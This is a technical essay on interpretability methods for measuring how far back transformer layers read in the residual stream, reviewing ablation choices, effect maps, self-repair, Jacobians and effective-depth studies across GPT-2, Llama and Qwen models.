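Suppose the loss depends only on the share of connections that are missing, and we define the horizon as the point where that share is no more than 10%. GPT-2 XL would then have a horizon of 33 layers and GPT-2 small a horizon of 8, about two thirds of the depth in each case. Running Miller's script on models of many depths could therefore produce a horizon that looks proportional to depth even if distance had no effect.

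### How much the type of ablation can matter

The horizon test has the same form as the usual test of a proposed circuit, in which researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still behaves as before. They call the result the circuit's *faithfulness*. In the horizon test, the circuit contains every component in the model but only the short connections between them. Problems with faithfulness scores are therefore likely to affect measured horizons too.

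*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that researchers make in such a test. They decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and which token positions to ablate. They also decide whether the ablation should destroy the model's normal behaviour or restore it, and whether to apply it to the circuit or to everything else. Seven earlier studies reviewed in the paper each made a different combination of these choices.

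They tested how much this matters on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary." Its discoverers reported that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one when they ablated whole components outside the circuit by replacing them with averages.

Miller and colleagues found that other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0% for the same circuit. When they ablated single connections at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. This worried them because that method most closely matches the original claim about the circuit. Replacing outputs with those from another text gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and averaging over more texts raised the scores.

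The circuit matched the model fairly well on average but not on many individual sentences, and a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The average loss in a horizon test could hide similar variation between tokens.

In another experiment, Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer whose weights came from a short program, so they knew exactly how it worked. One connection carried a token's position to a later attention head. Replacing this signal with one from another text did no harm, because the positions were the same in every text. Replacing it with zeros removed position information that the model needed. Whether the connection counted as part of the circuit therefore depended on the type of ablation. The post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports that the two methods can also identify different attention heads as responsible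 for the same behaviour.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation is part of the question. They would use zeros to find everything the model needs to produce a name in the right place, and averages to find only how it chooses between names. Similarly, when measuring the horizon, zeros test whether a layer can do without older outputs entirely, while averages test whether it can do without what those outputs contain about this particular text. The two tests can give different horizons, and the one using averages is closer to what circuit researchers usually want to know.

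### An improved procedure

Modest changes to Miller's script could fix most of these problems. One is to choose the loss threshold before looking at any curve. The threshold could be an increase of 0.05, which corresponds to giving the correct next token about 5% less probability, or a fixed percentage of the gap between the intact model's loss and its loss at a horizon of 0. In GPT-2 XL this gap is almost 6, so 1% of it would be about 0.06. A looser threshold gives a shorter horizon for the same curve. If changing the threshold changes which of two models has the longer horizon, the comparison isn't reliable.

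The averages should come from many more than 100 texts, and from different texts than those used to measure the loss. Miller used the same 100 for both, so each text contributed 1% of the averages that were supposed to hide it. Noisy averages mainly increase the loss at short horizons, where they replace the most outputs. Repeating the test with outputs from randomly chosen other texts, and with zeros, would also be useful. If all three curves cross the threshold at about the same horizon, the type of ablation matters little. If only the curve for zeros crosses it much later, the layers probably depend on something from far back that is the same in every text, such as position.

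The next choice is between original and recomputed outputs. Let $y_i$ be what layer $i$ writes in the original run, $\bar{y}_i$ its average and $\tilde{y}_i$ what it writes during the test. If we treat each layer as one unit and keep the embedding $h_0$ visible throughout, a restricted layer $j$ receives

$$x_j = h_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{j-k-1} \bar{y}_i + \sum_{i=j-k}^{j-1} z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is either $y_i$ or $\tilde{y}_i$. With the original outputs $y_i$, the test measures how much each layer needs old information when everything it can still see is correct. With the recomputed outputs $\tilde{y}_i$, it measures whether the model as a whole could work without the long connections. Running both would show how much of the damage comes from compounding. If the first curve reached the threshold at 10 layers and the second only at 25, individual layers would need little from more than 10 layers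 back, but their small errors would add up. With recomputed outputs, later layers may also compensate for some of the damage, which would make the horizon look shorter.

In both versions, the read-out should receive the embedding and the full set of new outputs,

$$h_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} \tilde{y}_i.$$

One run could truncate only what the layers read and leave the read-out intact, so that any increase in loss comes from the layers' missing input. A separate run could truncate only the read-out. If direct contributions from early layers account for much of Miller's curve, truncating the read-out alone should greatly increase loss at short and medium horizons.

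Turner suggested dealing with the layers near the input by choosing the longest horizon in advance and restricting only the layers beyond it. For horizons up to 20 in GPT-2 XL, this means restricting layers 20 to 47. Each one-layer increase in the horizon then restores exactly 28 connections, one for each restricted layer. The null curve becomes a straight line, so a curve that falls quickly and then levels off is better evidence that nearby layers matter more.

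Turner noted that the test can't measure the horizon of the first 20 layers. A limit of 20 layers may also be too short for GPT-2 XL, because its loss was still falling steeply up to 25 in Miller's experiment. A limit of 30 would leave 18 layers to restrict. In GPT-2 small, the same fraction would be about 8 layers, leaving only 4 to restrict.

Even if the null curve is straight, badly damaged models or compounding errors could still distort the results. To check for this, the test needs a control that cuts the same number of connections regardless of distance. At a horizon of $k$, the real test cuts layer $j$'s $j-k$ oldest inputs, while the control cuts $j-k$ inputs chosen at random from all $j$ earlier layers. With a horizon of 10, for example, layer 40 would lose its inputs from 30 randomly chosen earlier layers instead of layers 0 to 29. The experimenter would repeat the control with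 many random choices and compare its average loss with the real test's loss.

The run that cuts the oldest layers and the run that cuts random ones remove the same amount from each layer, so the number of cuts can't explain a difference between them. If cutting the oldest layers does much less damage, the model depends more on recent layers. If the two curves are about the same, the comparison gives no evidence that distance matters, even if the loss falls smoothly.

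Even this control leaves one ambiguity, because more layers lose access to early layers than to later ones. At a horizon of 10, all 28 restricted layers lose layer 0, but only seven of them lose layer 30. If layer 0 is especially important, the loss will be high because of what layer 0 does, not how far away it is. A simple check is to make layer 0 visible to every layer and run the test again, then do the same for the next few layers. If restoring a single early layer removes most of the extra loss, the model reads that layer from far away but may otherwise have a short horizon.

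The measured horizon is then the smallest $k$ for which the extra loss is below the threshold at $k$ and at every longer horizon tested. Reporting how many tokens had a much higher loss at that horizon would show whether the average hides rare but important long-range reading. If no horizon up to 20 layers meets the threshold, the horizon is longer than 20 layers.

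## Measuring the effect of one layer on another

The truncation experiment gives one loss for each horizon but doesn't show which connections the model misses. An alternative is to remove one layer at a time and measure the change in every later layer. The results form a map with one entry for each pair of layers, or 3,160 entries for the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B. If each layer read only the 10 before it, a map of direct effects would have values near zero for every pair more than 10 layers apart.

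### Two ways to remove a layer

To measure total effects, Csordás and colleagues record the residual stream at every layer in a normal run, then run the same prompt again without layer $s$:

$$\bar{h}_{s+1} = \bar{h}_s.$$

The bars mark values from the altered run. If $c_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$ is the contribution of layer $l$, the total effect of layer $s$ on layer $l$ is

$$T(s,l) = \frac{\lVert c_l - \bar{c}_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}.$$

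A value of 0 means that layer $l$'s output is unchanged. If the layer stops writing, the value is 1.

To measure direct effects, they keep the original run and change the input of the later layer only. Layer $l$ receives

$$\bar{h}_l = h_l - c_s,$$

and the direct effect $D(s,l)$ is the relative change in what it writes, calculated with the same ratio.

The formula in the preprint is different. It subtracts $h_s$, the whole stream that enters layer $s$, although the text describes removing the layer's contribution. This is probably a slip in notation, and *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* subtracts $h_{s+1} - h_s$ in its version of the experiment. Taken literally, the printed formula would leave layer $l$ with

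$$h_l - h_s = \sum_{i=s}^{l-1} c_i,$$

which contains the output of layer $s$ and removes everything older. That is Turner's truncated stream, applied to a single layer. It would be a useful measurement for estimating the horizon, but it does not isolate the effect of layer $s$.

Anyone reimplementing the method can check their code on neighbouring layers. Skipping layer $s$ and subtracting its contribution both give layer $s+1$ the stream $h_s$, so the direct and total effects on that layer must be identical.

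### A three-layer example

An example model has three layers, a stream of four numbers and no normalisation. The stream enters layer 1 as $(2,0,0,0)$. Layer 1 copies the first number into the second place, adding $(0,2,0,0)$. Layer 2 reads the second number and writes three times its value into the third place, adding $(0,0,6,0)$. Layer 3 reads the third number and writes half of it into the fourth place.

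| Run | Input to layer 3 | Layer 3 writes | Effect of layer 1 on layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 2, 6, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 3) | |
| Layer 1 removed from layer 3's input only | (2, 0, 6, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 3) | Direct effect: 0 |
| Layer 1 skipped | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Total effect: 1 |

Layer 3 never reads what layer 1 wrote, but it writes nothing when layer 1 is missing, because layer 2 then has nothing to pass on. Layers 2 and 3 each need only the layer before them, so their horizon is one layer. The total effect alone would suggest that layer 3 reads two layers back.

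The example also shows why the slip in the formula matters. Layer 3 depends entirely on layer 2, so the direct effect of layer 2 on layer 3 should be 1. Subtracting layer 2's contribution gives 1. Subtracting $h_2 = (2,2,0,0)$ instead leaves $(0,0,6,0)$. Given this input, layer 3 writes the same vector as before, so the measured effect is 0.

### What the maps show in Llama 3.1 70B

For these maps, Csordás and colleagues again used ten randomly chosen problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. For each pair of layers, they kept the largest effect on any token in any of the problems.

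Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. But the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the model's predictions. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the late layers make separate adjustments to the prediction instead of building on each other's results. Truncating the read-out is misleading in this case.

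One experiment tested whether the late layers compute anything that other tokens use. It skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effects only after that position, so any change had to reach the later tokens through attention. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on the later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 gave similar results for future tokens, as did the instruction-tuned 70B model. The split was weaker in Qwen 3. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also reports that models underuse their depth, based on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

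The weak effects among late layers are evidence against a short horizon. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, if skipping any one of layers 40 to 74 barely changes what layer 75 writes, most of what layer 75 depends on should come from the embedding and layers 0 to 39, which are at least 36 layers back. Csordás and colleagues make the related point that the residual stream must hold all the information the late layers need at the same time, so its width may be a bottleneck.

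Each late layer writes a vector that is small compared with the residual stream, so removing one layer's output changes the next layer's input only slightly. Layer 75 could still depend on layers 40 to 74 as a group. Testing this would require removing all of their outputs from layer 75's input at once.

If late layers in the other two Llama models also depended mainly on the first half, the required reach would grow with depth, which would be a proportional horizon. The last layer would have to read back at least 16 layers in the 32-layer 8B model, 40 in the 70B model and 63 in the 126-layer 405B model. But the total-effect maps for the 8B and 405B models cover only future tokens, so they don't show whether late layers are independent at the current token.

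The map of direct effects is more relevant to how far back layers read, because it excludes effects passed through intermediate layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the map shows scattered strong effects, and Csordás and colleagues note that interacting layers are "not necessarily spatially close to each other." Some of these pairs of layers probably belong to mechanisms like the induction circuit.

In Qwen 3 32B, an even clearer example, the early layers seem to make little use of what previous layers computed at earlier tokens. Around layer 40, the model starts to combine information across tokens, and a single layer reads the outputs of many previous layers and moves most of that information to later tokens. If each layer could read only the previous 10 or 15 layers, the model could not do this directly.

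### Rare connections and the choice of a maximum

These strong distant effects show that long-range reading occurs, but not how often. Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum because a model might use some later layers only rarely, when a problem requires deep computation. The maximum can exaggerate the importance of rare connections for a horizon based on average loss.

Suppose a connection has an effect of 0.9 on one token in a thousand and 0.02 on the others. Its average effect is about 0.021, but its maximum is 0.9. The measured maximum also depends on how much text the experimenter uses. The chance of including a token with the 0.9 effect is about 10% in a sample of 100 tokens and 63% in a sample of 1,000. With enough text, a map of maximum effects could show strong connections almost everywhere.

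Dividing by the size of the later layer's output makes the problem worse. If a layer usually writes a vector of norm 10 but writes one of norm 0.5 at some token, a change of 0.4 there counts as an effect of 0.8. Taking the maximum over tokens tends to select tokens like this one, even though the change is small compared with the layer's usual output.

Low values are more trustworthy, because a low maximum means the effect was low on every token in the sample. The finding that late layers barely affect each other is therefore better supported than the measured strength of any particular distant connection.

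A map made for estimating the horizon should report averages and high percentiles as well as maxima. One could then average the direct effects over all pairs $d$ layers apart:

$$\bar{D}(d) = \frac{1}{L-d}\sum_{s=0}^{L-1-d} D(s,s+d).$$

A plot of $\bar{D}(d)$ against $d$ for models of different depths would show whether direct reading fades over a similar number of layers or a similar fraction of depth. But the longest distances include only early source layers, since pairs 60 layers apart in an 80-layer model can start only from layers 0 to 19. Tracking each source layer's effect across all later layers would help separate the effect of distance from the importance of particular layers.

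Even an accurate average for each pair of layers would not determine the horizon, because the horizon test removes many old layers together. Suppose removing any one of 60 old layers changes a later layer's output by 5%. If the changes add linearly, removing all 60 changes the output by about 39% when the individual changes are at right angles to each other, and by 300% when they point in the same direction. Redundancy between old layers could further widen the gap between the effect of removing one layer and the effect of removing all of them.

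### Ablation during prompt processing

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* applies similar measurements to Qwen 3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The models answer ten GSM8K questions, generating up to 2,048 tokens per answer.

One of its experiments skips a layer while the model processes the question, then restores the layer while the model writes its answer. The answer tokens can still attend to the question, but the information stored there was computed without that layer. Any change during the answer must therefore come from the absence of what the layer would have contributed while the model processed the question, either directly or through later layers.

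The middle layers had the largest effects on later computation, both in this experiment and when the model skipped a layer throughout. They also had the largest direct effects. This pattern appeared in all five models, although the location and width of the middle region varied. As in Llama 3.1 70B, the last layers had little influence on other layers, but the earliest layers seem less important here than they did in that model.

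The difference could come from how the two sets of experiments average over tokens. For direct effects, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* averages the relative change over all positions, so a rare connection has little weight. For total effects, it averages each layer's output vectors over the sequence before comparing the two runs. If skipping a layer adds a vector at one token and subtracts the same vector at another, the changes cancel and the measured effect is zero. The measured total effects could therefore be too small, and their size can't be compared with that of the direct effects.

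The importance of middle layers also complicates the idea of a horizon. If a late layer depends more on layer 15 than on layer 30, its dependence does not simply fade with distance, so a single cutoff would describe the model poorly, whether set as a fixed number of layers or a fraction of depth.

### Erasing a token's residual stream

Csordás and colleagues use the name residual erasure for their ablation that replaces one token's stream with an average. For a token $t$ and a layer $l$, they set

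$$\bar{h}_{l+1}[t] = \tilde{h}_l,$$

where $\tilde{h}_l$ is the average stream at that layer over many GSM8K tokens. They then let the rest of the model run and record the largest change in the predicted probabilities for any answer token.

In Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, erasing tokens in an arithmetic problem had a large effect until about the middle of the model and little effect after that. All the tokens stopped mattering at about the same depth, including those needed for later steps of the calculation. Results for questions that required combining two facts were less clear, but the second half of the model again had little effect. The Qwen 3 models used tokens in more of their layers, but the number of layers did not seem to depend on the step of the calculation.

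Csordás and colleagues took this as evidence that the models don't solve a problem step by step through their layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* finds some evidence for the opposite, using stories about family relationships that take varying numbers of steps to work out. Pretrained models generally needed more layers to combine information across tokens as the chain of relationships got longer, and the pattern was clearer in models fine-tuned on the task. So the depth at which a model stops using a token may depend on the task.

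Residual erasure shows when the model stops reading a token, but it doesn't measure the horizon because it doesn't show which layer wrote the information being read. Suppose a head in layer 35 reads a number from the question. It might use the embedding, something layer 5 wrote, or something layer 34 wrote. Erasure removes all three at once, so the result would be the same in each case. Distinguishing them would require removing a single layer's contribution to the stream at that token, and only from the input of layer 35.

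### How models compensate for missing parts

All of these methods assume that the change after an ablation reflects what the missing component normally did, but later components can behave differently when an earlier one is missing. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), researchers ablated one layer of attention heads, and a later layer appeared to take over its function. Such compensation is called *self-repair*.

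*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair for individual attention heads. In this work, a head's direct effect is what it adds to the score of the correct next token through the final read-out, without passing through later layers. Researchers compare how this direct effect changes when they ablate the head with how the model's actual score changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

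Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the score, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head normally adds 2 to the correct token's score, and ablating it removes this contribution. If the score falls by only 0.8, later components have offset the other 1.2, and self-repair is $-0.8 - (-2) = 1.2$.

The paper finds self-repair in several models on ordinary pretraining text, so it isn't limited to specially designed tasks. However, the repair is usually incomplete, and its size varies a lot between tokens.

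The rescaling that follows an ablation can act as a simple form of compensation. If an early layer writes $(3,0)$ and another writes $(0,4)$, the stream is $(3,4)$, and its second entry is 0.8 after rescaling to length 1. Without the first vector, the second entry becomes 1, so the next layer receives a 25% stronger signal from the second vector.

Self-repair makes total effects harder to interpret. If layer 20 compensates for a missing layer 10, layer 30 receives nearly the same information as before, so the total effect of layer 10 on layer 30 looks small. The total effect of layer 10 on layer 20 looks large, because layer 20 has changed its output to compensate. That entry in the map may represent a backup that is inactive in normal use.

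Measuring direct effects avoids the first problem, because only one later layer recomputes its output and the layers in between cannot respond. But the later layer can still compensate. If one of its heads becomes active only when an old vector is missing, removing the vector activates that head, which changes the layer's output and gives a large direct effect. The map would then show a long-range connection that normally does little except keep that head inactive.

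Direct effects can also exaggerate how much the whole model depends on a connection, because they leave out repair by other layers. This is why *The Hydra Effect* found that direct and total effects on a model's output were much less correlated than one would expect. A truncation test with recomputed outputs includes this repair, so it may give a shorter horizon than a map of direct effects.

### Following small changes with Jacobians

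Another approach avoids removing anything. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculate how a tiny change in the stream entering a layer would change the stream leaving it. The *Jacobian* of a layer is the matrix of all these rates of change:

$$J_l = \frac{\partial h_{l+1}}{\partial h_l} = I + R_l.$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of the change that passes along the stream unchanged, and $R_l$ represents the resulting change in what the layer writes.

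The matrices also give approximate versions of the two effects. If the contribution $c_s$ of an earlier layer is small enough, then

$$D(s,l) \approx \frac{\lVert R_l\,c_s \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}, \qquad T(s,l) \approx \frac{\lVert R_l\,J_{l-1}\cdots J_{s+1}\,c_s \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}.$$

To measure the direct effect, we apply the later layer to the old vector itself, whereas for the total effect we first pass the vector through every layer in between. In the three-layer example, the direct effect $R_3 c_1$ is zero because layer 3 does not read the second number. The vector $J_2 c_1 = (0,2,6,0)$ includes what layer 2 wrote in response to $c_1$, and the total effect $R_3 J_2 c_1$ is $(0,0,0,3)$. The approximations are exact here because all three layers are linear.

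Fernando and Guitchounts calculated Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. In Llama, the norm of $R_l$ fell from about 96% of the norm of $J_l$ in early layers to about 52% in late ones. Late layers therefore alter changes to the stream less than early layers do, which would help the model keep old information readable.

They also checked whether each layer's strongest output directions matched the directions the next layer was most sensitive to. The overlap was close to the 1.6% expected by chance. One might expect a closer match if layers mainly read from the layer just before them. But the test compared only the 64 strongest directions out of 4,096, so layers could still pass information through weaker ones.

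To follow changes over longer distances, they multiplied the Jacobians from a given layer to the end of the model and calculated the *effective rank* of the product. This is roughly the number of directions that dominate the result. With singular values $\sigma_i$, which measure how much the product stretches different directions, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

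In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers. In Gemma, it was 5.9 for all 42 layers. In OLMo, it was about 326 before training and 42 at the end of pretraining, so most of the reduction came from training rather than the architecture.

Fernando and Guitchounts interpret this as a bottleneck that limits how many independent features can pass through the whole model. But the effective rank can be low even if the other directions survive. Suppose a model stretches 7 directions by a factor of 1,000 and keeps the other 4,089 at their original size. The effective rank would be about 7.1, even though no information was lost. Normalisation would shrink the unstretched directions but not erase them.

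The product also combines direct reading with every possible relay, so it cannot give a horizon by itself. A map based on $R_l c_s$ would be closer to what is needed to measure the horizon, but removing a layer's entire output can switch on a neuron that a small change would leave off. The Jacobian would not capture this or any self-repair that depends on it.

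## What measures of effective depth show as models grow

Many studies measure *effective depth*, meaning how much of a model's depth does distinct work, rather than how far back its layers read. Each study measures it differently. Effective depth matters here because researchers have measured it in models of several sizes, which they have rarely done for the horizon.

Effective depth and the horizon can differ greatly. Imagine a 48-layer model in which the first 10 layers do all the distinct computation. The other 38 read those results directly, and each makes a small, independent adjustment to the prediction. The effective depth is about 10, but the last layer reads back at least 38 layers. In a second 48-layer model, every layer performs a new computation on the previous layer's output and reads nothing older. Its effective depth is 48 and its horizon is one layer. Llama 3.1 70B looks more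 like the first model, since its late layers barely build on each other and some layers directly affect distant ones.

Effective depth can still be informative if it shows where a stage of processing ends in a model. Suppose models finish one step a quarter of the way through and use the result halfway through. Those points are 3 layers apart in a 12-layer model and 12 apart in a 48-layer model. Unless layers in between relay the result, the distance back that layers read must grow with depth.

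### Three criteria in the Qwen 2.5 series

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, by Hu, Zhou and Zhang, compared Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The two smallest have 28 layers each, the 14-billion-parameter model has 48, and the 32-billion-parameter model has 64. The paper defined effective depth in three ways.

The first definition, the cosine criterion, compares the direction of what each layer writes with the direction of the residual stream. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. As in Llama 3.1 70B, many layers in the first half of these models write partly against the residual stream, while later layers write partly along it. The effective depth is the layer where the average similarity changes from negative to positive.

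The other two definitions use the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final read-out to the stream at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. This gives a provisional prediction at every layer. KL divergence measures how much the provisional and final probabilities differ, and under the KL criterion, the effective depth is the layer where this divergence falls below half its maximum. Under the overlap criterion, it is the first layer where the overlap between the five most likely tokens in the two predictions exceeds 0.3.

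The following results are for the base models (those without instruction tuning) on GSM8K. Each entry is the number of layers up to the transition, with its share of total depth in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Cosine | KL | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 17 (0.61) | 23 (0.82) | 24 (0.86) |
| 7B | 28 | 12 (0.43) | 24 (0.86) | 25 (0.89) |
| 14B | 48 | 31 (0.65) | 41 (0.85) | 46 (0.96) |
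| 32B | 64 | 47 (0.73) | 58 (0.91) | 60 (0.94) |

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models have more effective layers, but that these layers make up a stable share of total depth. The cosine results in the table range from 0.43 to 0.73, which doesn't fit that description well. The largest drop is between the 1.5B and 7B models, which have the same number of layers, so depth cannot explain it. The comparison also mixes size with training, because the two smaller base models are versions specialised for maths and the two larger ones are not.

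The shares vary less in other comparisons. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, the same four models have cosine shares of 0.61, 0.61, 0.58 and 0.69. On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned models have cosine shares of 0.75, 0.75, 0.69 and 0.73. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are somewhat unstable, especially the two based on the logit lens. For one 1.5B model trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the KL criterion gives a share of 0.07 on GSM8K but 0.75 on HellaSwag and 0.89 on competition maths.

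Even with this much noise, the cosine results rule out a transition at a fixed layer. If the transition always came after 17 layers, as in the 1.5B base model, it would come 27% of the way through a 64-layer model. Every cosine result for the 32B models puts it at least 67% of the way through. But the series includes only three depths, and the models also differ in width.

The logit-lens results look different if we count the layers left after the transition. The four base models have 4, 3, 2 and 4 layers left under the overlap criterion, and 5, 4, 7 and 6 under the KL criterion. If the share left under the overlap criterion had stayed at the 1.5B model's 14%, the 32B model would have about 9. The last phase of prediction may therefore take a roughly fixed number of layers, even if the earlier phases take more layers in deeper models.

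A layer can also write new features when its output has a positive cosine with the stream. Csordás and colleagues warn that the measure can miss these features if the layer strengthens old ones at the same time. For example, if a layer's output has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the stream, the part at right angles to the stream has $\sqrt{1-0.2^2} \approx 0.98$ of the output's length. Nearly all of the vector could be new information, yet the criterion would place the layer after the transition.

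### Matching the layers of two models

Csordás and colleagues compared models of different depths more directly by predicting the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They trained a separate linear map for each pair of layers, one from each model. With 28 layers in one model and 48 in the other, this makes 1,344 maps. If $f_{lm}$ is the map from layer $m$ of the small model to layer $l$ of the large one, the prediction error is

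$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{14B} - f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5B}) \rVert}{\lVert h_l^{14B} \rVert}.$$

Csordás and colleagues reasoned that if the large model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, the small model's activations should predict only about as many of the large model's layers as the small model has. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, layer 14 of the small model should correspond to about layer 24 of the large one. They describe the large model as a "stretched out" version of the small one that takes smaller steps. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) suggests that more efficient language models may need architectures that encourage layers to build on each other's results.

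If larger models stretch the same steps over more layers, that would support a horizon proportional to depth. Two steps at layers 7 and 14 of the small model would move to about layers 12 and 24 of the large one, so the distance between them would grow from 7 layers to 12. If the later step reads the earlier one directly in both models, it must read farther back by the same factor.

A linear fit cannot show how far back a layer reads. In the large model, layer 24 might read what layer 12 wrote, or it might read a copy that layer 20 made. The linear maps could fit about equally well in both cases, because they only compare the contents of the stream. A proportional layout is therefore compatible with a fixed horizon if the deeper model has more layers that copy earlier information forward.

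The layers of any two language models are likely to match somewhat by relative depth. Both models start with the same tokens and predict the same text, so their early layers should resemble each other, and so should their late layers. If their residual streams change gradually in between, the best-matching layers will tend to be at similar relative depths, even if the models use different intermediate steps.

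The error measure can also miss new computation. Suppose the large model computes a feature that the small one lacks, and this feature accounts for 1% of the stream's squared norm. A map that predicts everything else perfectly would have an error of only 0.1, even though the missing feature could be essential for some tasks. The result also comes from only one pair of models, which differ in width as well as depth.

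### Earlier evidence from stages and layer pruning

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that language models process text in four stages. Early layers combine nearby tokens into words and names, and the next layers build features that describe their meaning. Later layers turn these features into candidate predictions, and the last layers remove features that would interfere with the final prediction.

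They found signs of these stages in models with 12 to 48 layers, including all four sizes of GPT-2. For example, neurons that promote particular next tokens begin to appear around the middle of a model and are most common at roughly 85% of its depth, which is about layer 10 in GPT-2 small and layer 41 in GPT-2 XL. The logit-lens results in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* show a similar pattern. When models complete stories about family relationships, words such as "aunt" and "brother" become the most likely predictions about two thirds of the way through. This point differs between model families but is fairly consistent within each family.

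Lad and colleagues also deleted individual layers and swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token, although changing the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one. After a swap, the layer that now runs first no longer receives the output of its former predecessor. If each layer relied mainly on the layer just before it, losing that output should do severe damage, so the result is hard to reconcile with a horizon of only one layer.

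Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers and then repaired the models with a small amount of further training. They tested models with 32 to 80 layers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving. As they removed more layers, accuracy barely changed up to a threshold that varied widely by model family, then fell sharply to the level of random guessing. The threshold was 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models.

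Even these removable layers contributed something. The loss on ordinary text rose steadily as Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, and removing any of them reduced performance on GSM8K. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B and showed that a layer's apparent importance on MMLU also depends on the scoring method. Only the earliest layers seemed important when they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, but removing middle or late layers also caused large drops in score when the models had to write out their answers.

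Song and colleagues found even greater sensitivity on GSM8K, where removing any one of a few layers from Qwen 3 8B lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. A measured horizon could likewise be short for multiple-choice questions and much longer for written solutions.

### Similarity between layers

In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein measure how similar the residual stream is at different layers. They run 10,000 text passages through a model, average the stream over the tokens of each passage, and compare layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is 1 if two layers represent the passages in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and close to 0 if their representations are unrelated.

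Let $C_{ij}$ be the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$. For a model with $L$ layers, their definition of effective depth amounts to

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L}{1 + \frac{2}{L}\sum_{i<j} C_{ij}}.$$

This measure equals $L$ if the residual stream at each layer is unrelated to the stream at every other layer, and 1 if all layers have the same representation. The residual stream produces low values even when every layer does different work, so a low value doesn't show that most layers do nothing.

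To see why, suppose the stream starts at zero and each layer adds an unrelated update with the same covariance. After $i$ layers the stream contains $i$ updates, and all of them are still present after $j$ layers. The CKA between the two points is $i/j$. Adding up all pairs of layers, the denominator of $D_{\text{eff}}$ becomes

$$1 + \frac{2}{L}\sum_{i<j}\frac{i}{j} = 1 + \frac{2}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{j-1}{2} = \frac{L+1}{2},$$

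which gives a reference value of

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1}.$$

By this measure, effective depth is $24/13 \approx 1.85$ for a 12-layer model and $96/49 \approx 1.96$ for a 48-layer model. As a share of total depth, it falls from 15% to 4%, even though every layer in both models does completely distinct work. A falling ratio of effective depth to total depth is therefore not evidence that larger models waste their layers.

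Gahtan and colleagues calculated $D_{\text{eff}}$ for sixteen models with 6 to 64 layers. The results ranged from 1.08 to 2.30. Fifteen models were 21% to 44% below the reference value, and the other, Gemma 3 12B, fell below it only after they rescaled every token's stream to the same length. They attribute most of the gap to correlations between what different layers write.

Within a model family, $D_{\text{eff}}$ changed little with depth. In Qwen 3.5, it was 1.08 in the two 24-layer models and 1.34 in the 64-layer model. In OLMo 2, it rose from 1.12 at 16 layers to 1.18 at 40. The reference value is also almost constant, so these results don't show that the number of effective layers is fixed. Models with random weights also had similar ratios of $D_{\text{eff}}$ to total depth. For Qwen 3.5 27B, the ratio was 0.021 after training and 0.022 with random weights, so the measure mostly reflects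 the architecture.

Among the five Qwen 3.5 models, a lower $D_{\text{eff}}/L$ went with higher MMLU accuracy (the correlation was about −0.90). Because $D_{\text{eff}}$ varies little, a lower ratio mostly means that a model has more layers, and the models with more layers are also larger.

A layer can change what later layers can compute while barely changing the residual stream. For example, if a layer adds $(0,1)$ to a stream of $(10,0)$, the old and new streams have a cosine similarity of 0.995, yet a later neuron with the right weights can read the small addition.

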